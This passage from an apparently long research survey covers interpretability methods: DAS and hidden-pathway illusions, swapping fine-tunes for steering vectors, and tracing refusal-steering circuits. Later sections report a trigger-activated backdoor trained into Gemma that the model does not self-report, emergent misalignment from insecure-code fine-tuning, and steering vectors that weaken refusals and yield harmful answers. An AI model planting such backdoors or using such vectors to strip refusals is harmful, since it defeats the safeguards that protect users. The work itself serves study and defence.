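so h takes on the source prompt's value along v and keeps its own values in all perpendicular directions. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only W, or v. It raises the probability of the answer that would be correct if the variable had changed and everything else had stayed the same. Researchers then report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives that answer.

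Sutter and colleagues' result about overly flexible maps does not apply directly here, because the map is linear. But training selects for any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the unaltered model uses it.

### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the danger with a tiny network. Given a number x, the network computes h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which is always x. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second is connected but dormant, because its value is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

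Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The values along this direction differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should produce this output, but this one left the third unit unchanged. The difference along the patched direction came from the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, and the patch changed the output by activating the second unit, which is normally dormant.

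They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to, which should be "Mary". They trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, once in the hidden activations of layer 8's feed-forward block and once in the residual stream just after it. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with the share of answers it flipped in brackets. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

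| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

In the feed-forward block, patching the single direction has a sizeable effect, although replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Most of the single direction's effect depends on the part of it that the block's output matrix maps to zero. In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects.

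Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. The hidden activations of this block have 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected from the output. Activations along some of these will differ between the two kinds of prompt, and an optimiser can combine them with a direction that affects the output. They found such directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They advise patching the residual stream and also checking a direction's role by other means.

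Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object first to the test of removing the disconnected part. In the tiny network, the third unit is the obviously correct place to patch, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a part in the null space of the output weights (0, 2, 1). Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

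Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from real models weak. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues agree that the geometry will be common but see it as an ordinary fact about distributed representations, not an illusion.

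The first objection weakens the test more than the conclusion about GPT-2. Patching the whole block is a separate test, and it gave −8%. The block could still contain two real signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because random weights gave the same result. The low flip rate limits the importance of this one direction, but a component can matter without flipping answers by itself. For example, three components that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it. The objection to the factual-recall experiment seems right, because a direction fitted to one pair may not work for any other. The two sides may also be closer than their papers suggest, since Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

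### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so it can only transfer what the network itself computed there.

Let w be the gradient of the output with respect to h, and let Δ be h(source) − h. For small changes, replacing the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ. Replacing it only along a direction d changes the output by

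(w·d)(d·Δ)

These effects add up to w·Δ over a full set of perpendicular directions. The effect of a single direction can therefore exceed the total only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

The tiny network is linear, so the formula is exact there. With w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (4, 0, 4), the whole patch changes the output by 4. Three perpendicular directions contribute as follows:

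| Direction | Effect on the output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |

The patch through the dormant unit works because it includes the +4 in the first row and leaves out the −4 in the second. Other directions have a larger effect, and the largest, a change of about 8.3 in the output, comes from the direction halfway between those of w and Δ. A method trained only to enlarge the effect would choose that direction, producing an output of 9.3 even though the source's own output is 5.

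DAS with its usual training objective overshoots similarly. On movie reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole state. Across many models and tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by training DAS to match the effect of the whole patch rather than to maximise the probability of the new answer. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching on the median task. Part of its lead over other methods therefore comes from its training objective and is not evidence that it locates variables better.

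The comparison can't identify the right direction by itself. In the tiny network, the direction through the dormant unit and the direction of the third unit both match the whole patch exactly.

### Leaving the natural distribution

The patched activation in the tiny network was (3, 2, 1), which no input could produce, because every real input gives an activation of the form (x, 0, x). Grant and colleagues show that this is hard to avoid. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives the patched point (r, r), which is √2·r from the centre and so outside the disc. The same happens for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, if enough pairs are tried. Grant and colleagues also measured activations from mean-difference patching, SAE reconstruction and DAS, and found that all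 three departed from the natural distribution by more than natural samples differ from each other.

They call such a departure harmless if later layers ignore it, for example because it lies in their null space. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a network chooses class A if any of three units is active. Natural members of class A activate the first or the second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the mean difference between the classes makes the network classify both natural members of class B as A. Only the third unit becomes active for one of them, and only the first for the other, as in some natural members of class A. The same vector therefore has the same effect on the output for both inputs, but works through a hidden pathway on one and an ordinary pathway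 on the other.

Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. The third unit is misleading for someone who wants to know how the model recognises class A, but it is part of the answer for someone who wants to explain the vector. It can also cause side effects. In an extended version of the example, the patched input gives class A in most contexts but class C in some that would not produce C without the patch.

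Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training that pulls patched activations toward natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They caution that this does not rule out hidden pathways, and they leave open how to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Planting hidden pathways in real models

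In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches rely on a hidden pathway, so Liu and Chen planted pathways themselves in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

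where x is the input to a later feed-forward block and u is a fixed direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, but an intervention that pushes x far enough along u turns it on. To label an intervention that produced the desired answer, they switched the planted units off and ran it again. If the answer flipped, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

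There were four kinds of pathway. Silent pathways write their output through new units, hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron, and distributed pathways drive 64 existing neurons. In-range pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each one within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual. Liu and Chen then ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, mean-difference vectors at various strengths and several versions of DAS.

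Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones did not reliably detect wrong-mechanism successes. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a similar measure based on local principal components did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 across the four models. Neither exceeded 0.62 on the agreement task. Successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change in the activation alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger change. Two other measures did better in some cases but were unreliable. One of them, an algorithm from Grant and colleagues, had AUROCs ranging from 0.23 to 0.87.

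Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens downstream. They rerun the intervention while clamping every later feed-forward neuron at the last token to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. They then calculate the hidden-pathway contribution,

HPC = max(0, sign(LD)·(LD − LD(clamped))) / median |LD|

LD is the difference between the logits of the two possible answers after the intervention, and the median is over natural prompts. Suppose an intervention gives a difference of 4, clamping the neurons to their natural ranges reduces it to 1, and the median difference is 3. The HPC is then 1, because clamping reduced the difference by an amount equal to the median. Changes that have no effect on later layers give an HPC of zero.

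The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong-mechanism successes. Where a column covers several kinds of pathway, it shows the lowest and highest scores. For the last column, Liu and Chen projected the later activations onto nearby natural ones and then clamped them.

| Model and task | Nearest-neighbour distance, all pathways | Clamping: silent, hijacking, distributed | Clamping: in-range | Projection and clamping: in-range |
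|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.37–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.53 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
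| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The high scores in the middle column should be discounted somewhat. Liu and Chen made the labels by switching pathways off. Clamping a silent pathway does nearly the same thing, and they treat this case only as a sanity check. The scores are also averages over separate configurations of model, task and pathway. When they pooled the interventions from all configurations, GPT-2's scores on the gender task fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76. Clamping still beat the two distance measures in these checks.

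The case where no neuron leaves its range is unsolved. Clamping has little to correct, and although projection helps in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, no test that Liu and Chen tried on Qwen's gender task was reliably better than chance.

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models that contained planted pathways. On the gender task, 81 to 100% of its successes got more than half of their margin from silent, hijacking or distributed planted pathways. On the agreement task, this share was at most 7% in GPT-2 and 17 to 76% in the larger models. DAS seems to learn whichever route is easiest to use, and the natural signal for agreement is strong in GPT-2. When they barred DAS from the main directions that carry the real signal, it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of gender examples, mostly through planted pathways. High interchange accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model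 uses a learned direction.

A training penalty on unnatural downstream activity helped in GPT-2, the only model where it was tried. On the gender task, the penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not fix the barred version of DAS, whose remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted pathways.

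### How common hidden pathways are in unmodified models

Planted pathways show whether a test would detect a hidden pathway of a given kind, and whether DAS would exploit it. They can't show how often such pathways arise in training, because Liu and Chen chose how many to plant and how strong to make them.

To investigate that question, they ran the clamping test on the unmodified models. They measured the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1, which means that neurons outside their natural range contributed more than a full typical margin. For full patches, mean-difference vectors and ordinary DAS, that share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen.

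The exception was DAS in Qwen when Liu and Chen barred it from the leading direction of variation and from the direction that ordinary DAS had found. The HPC was above 1 in 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task and in 10 of 71 on the gender task. In Pythia-6.9B, the same procedure produced 2,232 successes over three tasks, none with an HPC above 1. The neurons involved in Qwen are also active on ordinary prompts, but the intervention pushed them outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases only candidates. Nobody knows the true mechanism, and clamping is itself an intervention, so later layers may compensate for it and distort the result.

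The low figures apply only to pathways that the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The 0.8% figure is therefore good evidence that standard patches on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons outside their range, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations of neurons within their ranges.

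Tanyel and Ayvaz's results from unmodified models look different from Liu and Chen's, but both can be true. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined six small models, one part of the sentence and one layer at a time, and found 4,630 places where whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect. At 4,300 of these, a direction trained with DAS did change the output. Most of the changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input, and about three quarters of the total effect disappeared when they froze the attention patterns. Liu and Chen's test would miss most of these effects because it clamps only feed-forward neurons and counts only interventions that produce the desired answer. Trained directions often change the output slightly from places where the model's own activity has no measurable effect, but they seldom flip an answer by driving individual neurons out of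 range.

Neither study settles how often ordinary steering relies on hidden pathways. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only patches that copy values from another run. Liu and Chen added mean-difference vectors, but only at a single token and for a choice between two words, whereas a steering vector usually acts on every token of a long answer.

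## Substitution experiments: replacing a fine-tune with a steering vector

Fine-tuning can change every layer of a model, and the change can differ from one input to the next. Several research groups suspect that much of this change amounts to something simpler, such as adding the same vector on every input. To test this by substitution, they remove the fine-tune, add the vector in its place and compare the resulting model's behaviour with that of the fine-tuned model.

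The comparison should include prompts unlike the training data, because two interventions that agree on familiar prompts may differ on others. The source of the vector also matters. If researchers extract it from the fine-tuned model, the swap tests what that particular fine-tune does. If they train a vector from scratch on the same examples, the swap tests only whether some vector can produce the behaviour, possibly through a different mechanism.

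### When an adapter is nearly constant

A rank-1 LoRA adapter has the weight change ΔW = b aᵀ. Given an activation h, it adds (a·h)b, so the direction is always b and the input determines only the amount.

If b = (1, 2) and a·h is 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 on three prompts, the adapter adds (2.9, 5.8), (3, 6) and (3.1, 6.2), and the constant vector (3, 6) is a good replacement. If a·h is instead 3 on half of the prompts and 0 on the others, the adapter adds (3, 6) to the first half and nothing to the second, which no constant vector can do. The average, (1.5, 3), is too weak on the first half, while (3, 6) changes prompts that the adapter leaves unchanged.

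Comparing directions would not reveal the difference, because everything a rank-1 adapter adds is parallel to b. If a·h were 3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the rest, any two additions would have a cosine similarity of 1 or −1, but the average addition over all the prompts would be zero.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive a more general condition. They multiply an adapter's weight change by a strength s and measure how fast h changes with s, starting from s = 0. Their steering vector is the average of this rate over a sample of prompts. It can go wrong in two ways. The effect of the adapter may not be proportional to s, which causes an error that grows with s². The rate may also differ between prompts, and the mean squared error from this source is at most

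L²Q²/2

where L is the largest distance between two activations in the sample and Q limits how quickly the rate can change as the activation changes.

The first error is zero at the rank-1 adapter's own output. The second is the variance of a·h times the squared length of b, which is 5. This gives about 0.03 for the three similar prompts and 11.25 for the adapter that switches on and off. In a whole network the first error matters too, because later layers do not respond in proportion to changes in their input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a similar first-order link and warns that the link may not hold for large changes.

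### Risk, functions and locations

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used substitution to explain out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model applies what it learned to questions quite unlike its training examples. For instance, a model trained to choose the riskier of two options, with no labels saying which is risky, will later describe itself as risk-seeking.

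They studied this in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. Besides the risk task, they trained the model to predict the outputs of a function such as 3x + 2, identified only by a random codename. They then asked it to describe the function in words or code. In a third task, they trained the model on distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, then asked it for the city's real name.

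Wang and colleagues first compared rank-64 adapters on the feed-forward blocks of every layer with a single adapter on one layer. On the risk task, one adapter around layer 22 did as well as adapters on every layer. On the functions and locations tasks, one adapter on a well-chosen layer produced out-of-context reasoning, but adapters on every layer produced almost none. For those two tasks, the vector therefore replaces a one-layer adapter, and we can infer little from its success about ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

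To see what a one-layer adapter was adding, researchers recorded its output at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of outputs had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, meaning they lay along nearly the same line. The adapter had rank 64 and could have used 64 directions, so this result was not guaranteed, although adapters with random weights also produce fairly parallel changes. The absolute cosine similarity doesn't measure sign or length, so the adapter could still have been adding different amounts to different prompts.

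Replacing the adapter with a steering vector is a better test. Wang and colleagues extracted a vector from each adapter by taking either the first principal component of its outputs or the average of those outputs after scaling each to length one. They scaled the vector to match the average amount that the adapter added in that direction. On the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on the test questions for all three tasks.

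On the risk task, the experimenters added the trained vector only at the last token before the answer, and on the other two tasks only at the codename. The vector is constant, but the experimenters set the condition for adding it. An adapter acts at every token, so replacing it with the vector doesn't explain what it does at the other tokens.

The obvious steering vector for City 12345 is the activation for "London" minus the activation for the codename. Steering with such differences worked in early layers, but the vectors learned for functions had very low cosine similarity to them. Five training runs on the same function also produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. This is better evidence that dissimilar vectors can have the same effect than Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments, where it was unclear whether the vectors had any effect.

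Wang and colleagues also tried to read the vectors by multiplying them by the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores. For the vector that made the model choose safe options, the top ten tokens included "cautious", words for lowering or reducing in several languages, and "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, the top ten included "teger", "URI" and "engender". On the risk task, the vectors trained from scratch were somewhat less readable than the extracted ones.

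They hypothesize that the base model already represents concepts such as risk and uses them in many circuits, so pushing the model toward such a concept both improves its performance on the training task and changes its answers about itself. If that's right, a model that has become more inclined toward everything to do with risk may say that it prefers risk without having access to any facts about its own choices.

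In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues extended the test to insecure code and to a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word. They then asked each model about its own behaviour. The table shows the share of answers that described it correctly.

| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
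|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| One rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The vectors come close to the rank-1 adapter, though this is an easier swap than the one in Gemma 3, because a rank-1 adapter already writes along a single direction. Bozoukov and colleagues describe what the vectors induce as self-awareness, but a separate topic vector for each task would explain the scores at least as well as any form of self-knowledge. The vectors for risk and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and using one on the other's questions gave scores of only 0.10 to 0.22. Some of the questions also asked for a one-word answer, such as whether the model writes secure or insecure code, and a vector that simply makes "insecure"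 more likely would pass.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor into Gemma, so that it made risky choices when a trigger was in the prompt and safe choices otherwise. The adapter got nearly every held-out example of the task right, and so did a trained constant vector used in its place. The researchers had expected any constant vector to fail, since they added it at the last token whether or not the trigger was there.

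Attention can make the effect of a steering vector v depend on whether a trigger is in the prompt. An attention head scores each token by multiplying the current token's query vector with that token's key vector. Adding v to the last token's activation changes its query by roughly W_Q v, where W_Q is the head's query matrix, so a token's score rises if its key points in a similar direction to W_Q v. Suppose the last token attends equally to ten tokens, and v raises the trigger token's score by 3. The trigger's share of attention then rises from 10% to 69%. Without the trigger, no score rises and the shares stay at 10%. If the information the head copies from the trigger makes risky choices more likely, the same vector makes the model risky only when the trigger is present.

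To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the steered model but gave the last token the queries it had in the unsteered model. When they did so in all layers, the trigger stopped working. The changed queries are therefore necessary for the backdoor. The experiment doesn't show that the trigger token carries a push toward risk, which is the other half of the explanation, and Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. (Attention scores play a much smaller part in steering refusal.)

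The out-of-context test measured whether the model would report having a backdoor, and both the adapter and the vector did worse on it than the original model. They had not just memorised the training set, since both handled unseen examples of the training task almost perfectly. The attention route may explain the poor results. If a question about backdoors does not contain the trigger, the altered query has nothing to match, and a model can respond to a trigger without representing that it does so. Because the adapter failed in the same way, the result is not evidence against replacing it with the vector. It does show that matching a fine-tune on its own task, even on new examples, reveals little about what either intervention will do on other questions.

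### Keeping only the constant part

Gröger and colleagues ran the largest substitution test. They split what an adapter adds into a constant part, its average, and a part that varies with the input, then ran each adapter once with only the constant part and once with only the varying part. The table shows how much of the adapter's improvement over the base model remained in each case, across 18 models.

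| What the adapter learned | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits, such as answering in French or as a pirate | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations, such as repeating the last word | 92% | 57% |
| A letter cipher | 84% | 33% |
| A lookup table with 26 arbitrary entries | 64% | 19% |

In the first row, either part alone can produce most of the improvement. The percentages therefore add up to far more than 100, and the 85% is not the constant part's share of the improvement. Two other ways of removing the constant part left even more of the improvement, 84% and 75%. The constant part is thus sufficient for most of the effect on these tasks but mostly unnecessary. On the traits, it is closer to being both sufficient and necessary.

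Gröger and colleagues also trained constant vectors from scratch, one for each layer. Their average accuracy on the 17 tasks was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the base model. Equal averages could conceal different answers, so they checked which questions each method newly got right. Of those that one method solved, the other solved 82%. Chance would give 51%, and two training runs of the same method agreed on 82 to 85%. By this measure, the vectors are about as similar to a LoRA adapter as another LoRA adapter would be, which is much stronger evidence of behavioural equivalence than a matching score. (It is still a set of vectors, 26 of them in Gemma 2 2B, and not a single one.)

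Replacing a fine-tune with steering vectors fails when the fine-tune has to add a lot of new information. With a table of 500 arbitrary entries, the vectors reproduced only 23% of the entries, while LoRA reproduced 95%. The constant part of the LoRA adapter alone kept 14% of the adapter's improvement, compared with 76% for a table of 100 entries.

Whether a steering vector can replace a fine-tune also depends on the base model. When OLMo-2-7B had been pretrained on 9 billion tokens, a LoRA adapter could make it answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin writing systems, but constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, constant vectors worked for 38 to 41. Presumably the later model already had most of what it needed to write in these scripts, whereas the earlier adapters had to supply it.

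### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a worrying case of narrow training with broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) summarises follow-up work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. So a change along one direction at one place in the network can have broad effects. A constant vector might not have the same effects, because a rank-1 adapter can add different amounts on different prompts.

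Cao and colleagues tried the constant vector on six models, which they fine-tuned on insecure code. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the difference in h at each layer. They then added three times this average to the original model while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of answers that a judge model rated both harmful and coherent, first for StrongREJECT and then for HEx-PHI.

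| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 28.7 | 23.3 / 35.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 13.4 / 26.3 | 19.8 / 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 11.5 / 21.7 | 18.2 / 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 / 4.3 | 21.7 / 32.7 | 57.5 / 62.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.9 / 6.7 | 11.2 / 15.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 / 4.3 | 0.6 / 8.0 | 20.5 / 34.0 |

Vectors from medical, financial and extreme-sports training raised the rate, but vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not have a comparable effect, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

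This experiment shows convincingly that a vector can make a model broadly harmful, but it is much less convincing as a substitution. The natural strength for a replacement is 1, where the vector equals the average change that fine-tuning makes at that layer. At that strength, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of the StrongREJECT requests, against 19.8% for the fine-tuned model. The rate rose to 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent. In this model, Cao and colleagues also added vectors at four consecutive layers. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the total change was well beyond the average change from fine-tuning.

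The steered and fine-tuned models also behave differently. On StrongREJECT, fine-tuning made Gemma and Llama slightly less harmful than the originals, while the vectors made them considerably more harmful, so that increase can't be a reproduction of the fine-tune's effect. Harmful answers from the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B often contained irrelevant code (40 on a scale of 0 to 100), while those from the steered version contained much less (11). The steered model also complied with some requests that the fine-tuned one refused.

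The choice of test may be part of the reason. Cao and colleagues note that emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak because a misaligned model may still refuse a direct request for something harmful. Both of their benchmarks consist of direct requests, and they mention earlier work in which even random vectors weakened refusals. Open-ended questions like those of Betley and colleagues would have better tested whether the vector produces the same change as the fine-tune.

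### What a successful swap explains

Some researchers also conclude from successful swaps that the base model already had the ability. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, compared constant vectors with full fine-tuning on mathematics, training both with reinforcement learning. On school-level problems from the GSM8K dataset, the vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 66.0 to 87.2%, the same score as full fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vectors reached 79.9%, compared with 86.5% for full fine-tuning, and a rank-4 LoRA adapter closed most of the gap. Sinii and colleagues take the successes as evidence that the skills were already there, assuming that a vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones.

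A constant vector can store new information as well as draw out an ability the model already has. In experiments by Gröger and colleagues, constant vectors stored about 200 arbitrary lookup-table pairings that no model could have known beforehand. Testing on new items helps to distinguish stored information from an existing ability. Vectors trained on 8 of a table's 26 keys let the model answer 28% of prompts with those keys and 0.1% of prompts with the others. For traits and transformations, training on just 32 examples gave 83 to 92% of the full improvement on unseen instructions. This generalisation is good evidence for an existing ability, and the small size of the intervention adds little to that evidence.

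A successful swap also doesn't show how the vector works. In the later paper *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one vector at a time in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that many layers gave similar accuracy. A vector in an early layer doesn't simply turn into the later layer's vector on its way up, since the shifts it caused were nearly perpendicular to the later vectors. The direction still matters, because when they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original ones, both performed worse than the originals.

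The vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt, which gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. This second substitution explained more than the first because it identified a cause of the better answers, rather than only showing that a vector could produce them. Training made the model start its answer in a better way, which accounts for most of what this vector does. The vectors in earlier layers affect the final activation differently, so the explanation does not extend to them.

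Side effects are the least tested part of these comparisons. Gröger and colleagues tested each set of vectors on the 16 tasks it was not trained for. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points, the same as with random vectors of equal length, which suggests that the trained vectors do little general damage to multiple-choice performance. But the experiment didn't compare their side effects with those of the LoRA adapters they replace, so it can't show whether a vector and an adapter that help the model answer the same questions also have the same side effects.

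## Decomposition experiments: tracing an intervention part by part

A steering vector's effect passes through many layers before it changes the model's next word. Showing that a vector can match a fine-tune's behaviour reveals little about what happens in those layers. To study them, researchers have adapted the patching methods they use to explain ordinary behaviour. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced the effects of vectors that control refusal in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding such a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it weakens refusal of harmful ones.

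### Patching between steered and unsteered runs

Activation patching usually compares two prompts. Cheng and colleagues kept the text the same and varied only the steering. They let the steered model write a response, then fed that response to the model twice, once with the steering vector and once without. If each run had generated its own text, the activations would soon have differed because of the text as well as the vector.

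At each token of the response, they noted which next token each run preferred. After "I", for example, the steered run might prefer "cannot" and the unsteered run "can". The steering effect at that point is then the change in

m = logit("cannot") − logit("can")

They skipped tokens where the same continuation was most likely in both runs. This leaves out smaller shifts in probability, but a measure based on all the probabilities gave similar results in Gemma.

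They scored edges, which are the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Qwen 3 8B has 195,865 of them from the steering layer onwards. Patching them one at a time would take too long, so Cheng and colleagues estimated each edge's effect as

score = (u − u*) · g

Here u and u* are the upstream component's outputs with and without steering. The gradient g measures how fast m changes with the downstream component's input, averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and full.

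The averaging matters when a component responds only to a large change in its input. Suppose m stays flat until an input reaches 1, then rises by one for each further unit, and steering moves the input from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is zero, so using it alone would wrongly give the edge no effect. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives the true change of 1.

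Cheng and colleagues averaged these scores over all tokens and responses. They repeated the procedure on text that the unsteered model wrote, for both harmful and harmless requests.

### How many edges carry the effect

To get a circuit from the scores, they took the highest-scoring edges and dropped any that did not lie on a path from the steering layer to the output. They then steered the model while holding every edge outside the circuit at its unsteered value. With C for the circuit, M for all the edges and ∅ for none of them,

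faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If m is −2 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.8 when only the circuit can respond, faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85%. Cheng and colleagues used 85% as their threshold.

| Model | Edges from the steering layer on | Circuit with 85% faithfulness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
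| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

When only the edges outside the circuit could respond, almost none of the effect remained. The circuit is therefore sufficient for most of the effect and, as a whole, necessary for it. But the test uses text that the steered model wrote, so it doesn't show that the circuit alone would produce a refusal from scratch. The researchers also seem to have found and tested the circuits on the same requests. Overfitting is probably not a big problem, though, since circuits found using only one of the four sets of responses were also mostly faithful.

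Cheng and colleagues compared vectors from three methods in Gemma and Llama. The first method took a mean difference, the second trained a vector to make desired responses more likely, and the third trained one to make desired responses more likely than undesired ones. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet about 90% or more of the edges in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in the larger circuits for the others, compared with at most about 14% expected by chance. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas random circuits of twice the size carried less than 10%.

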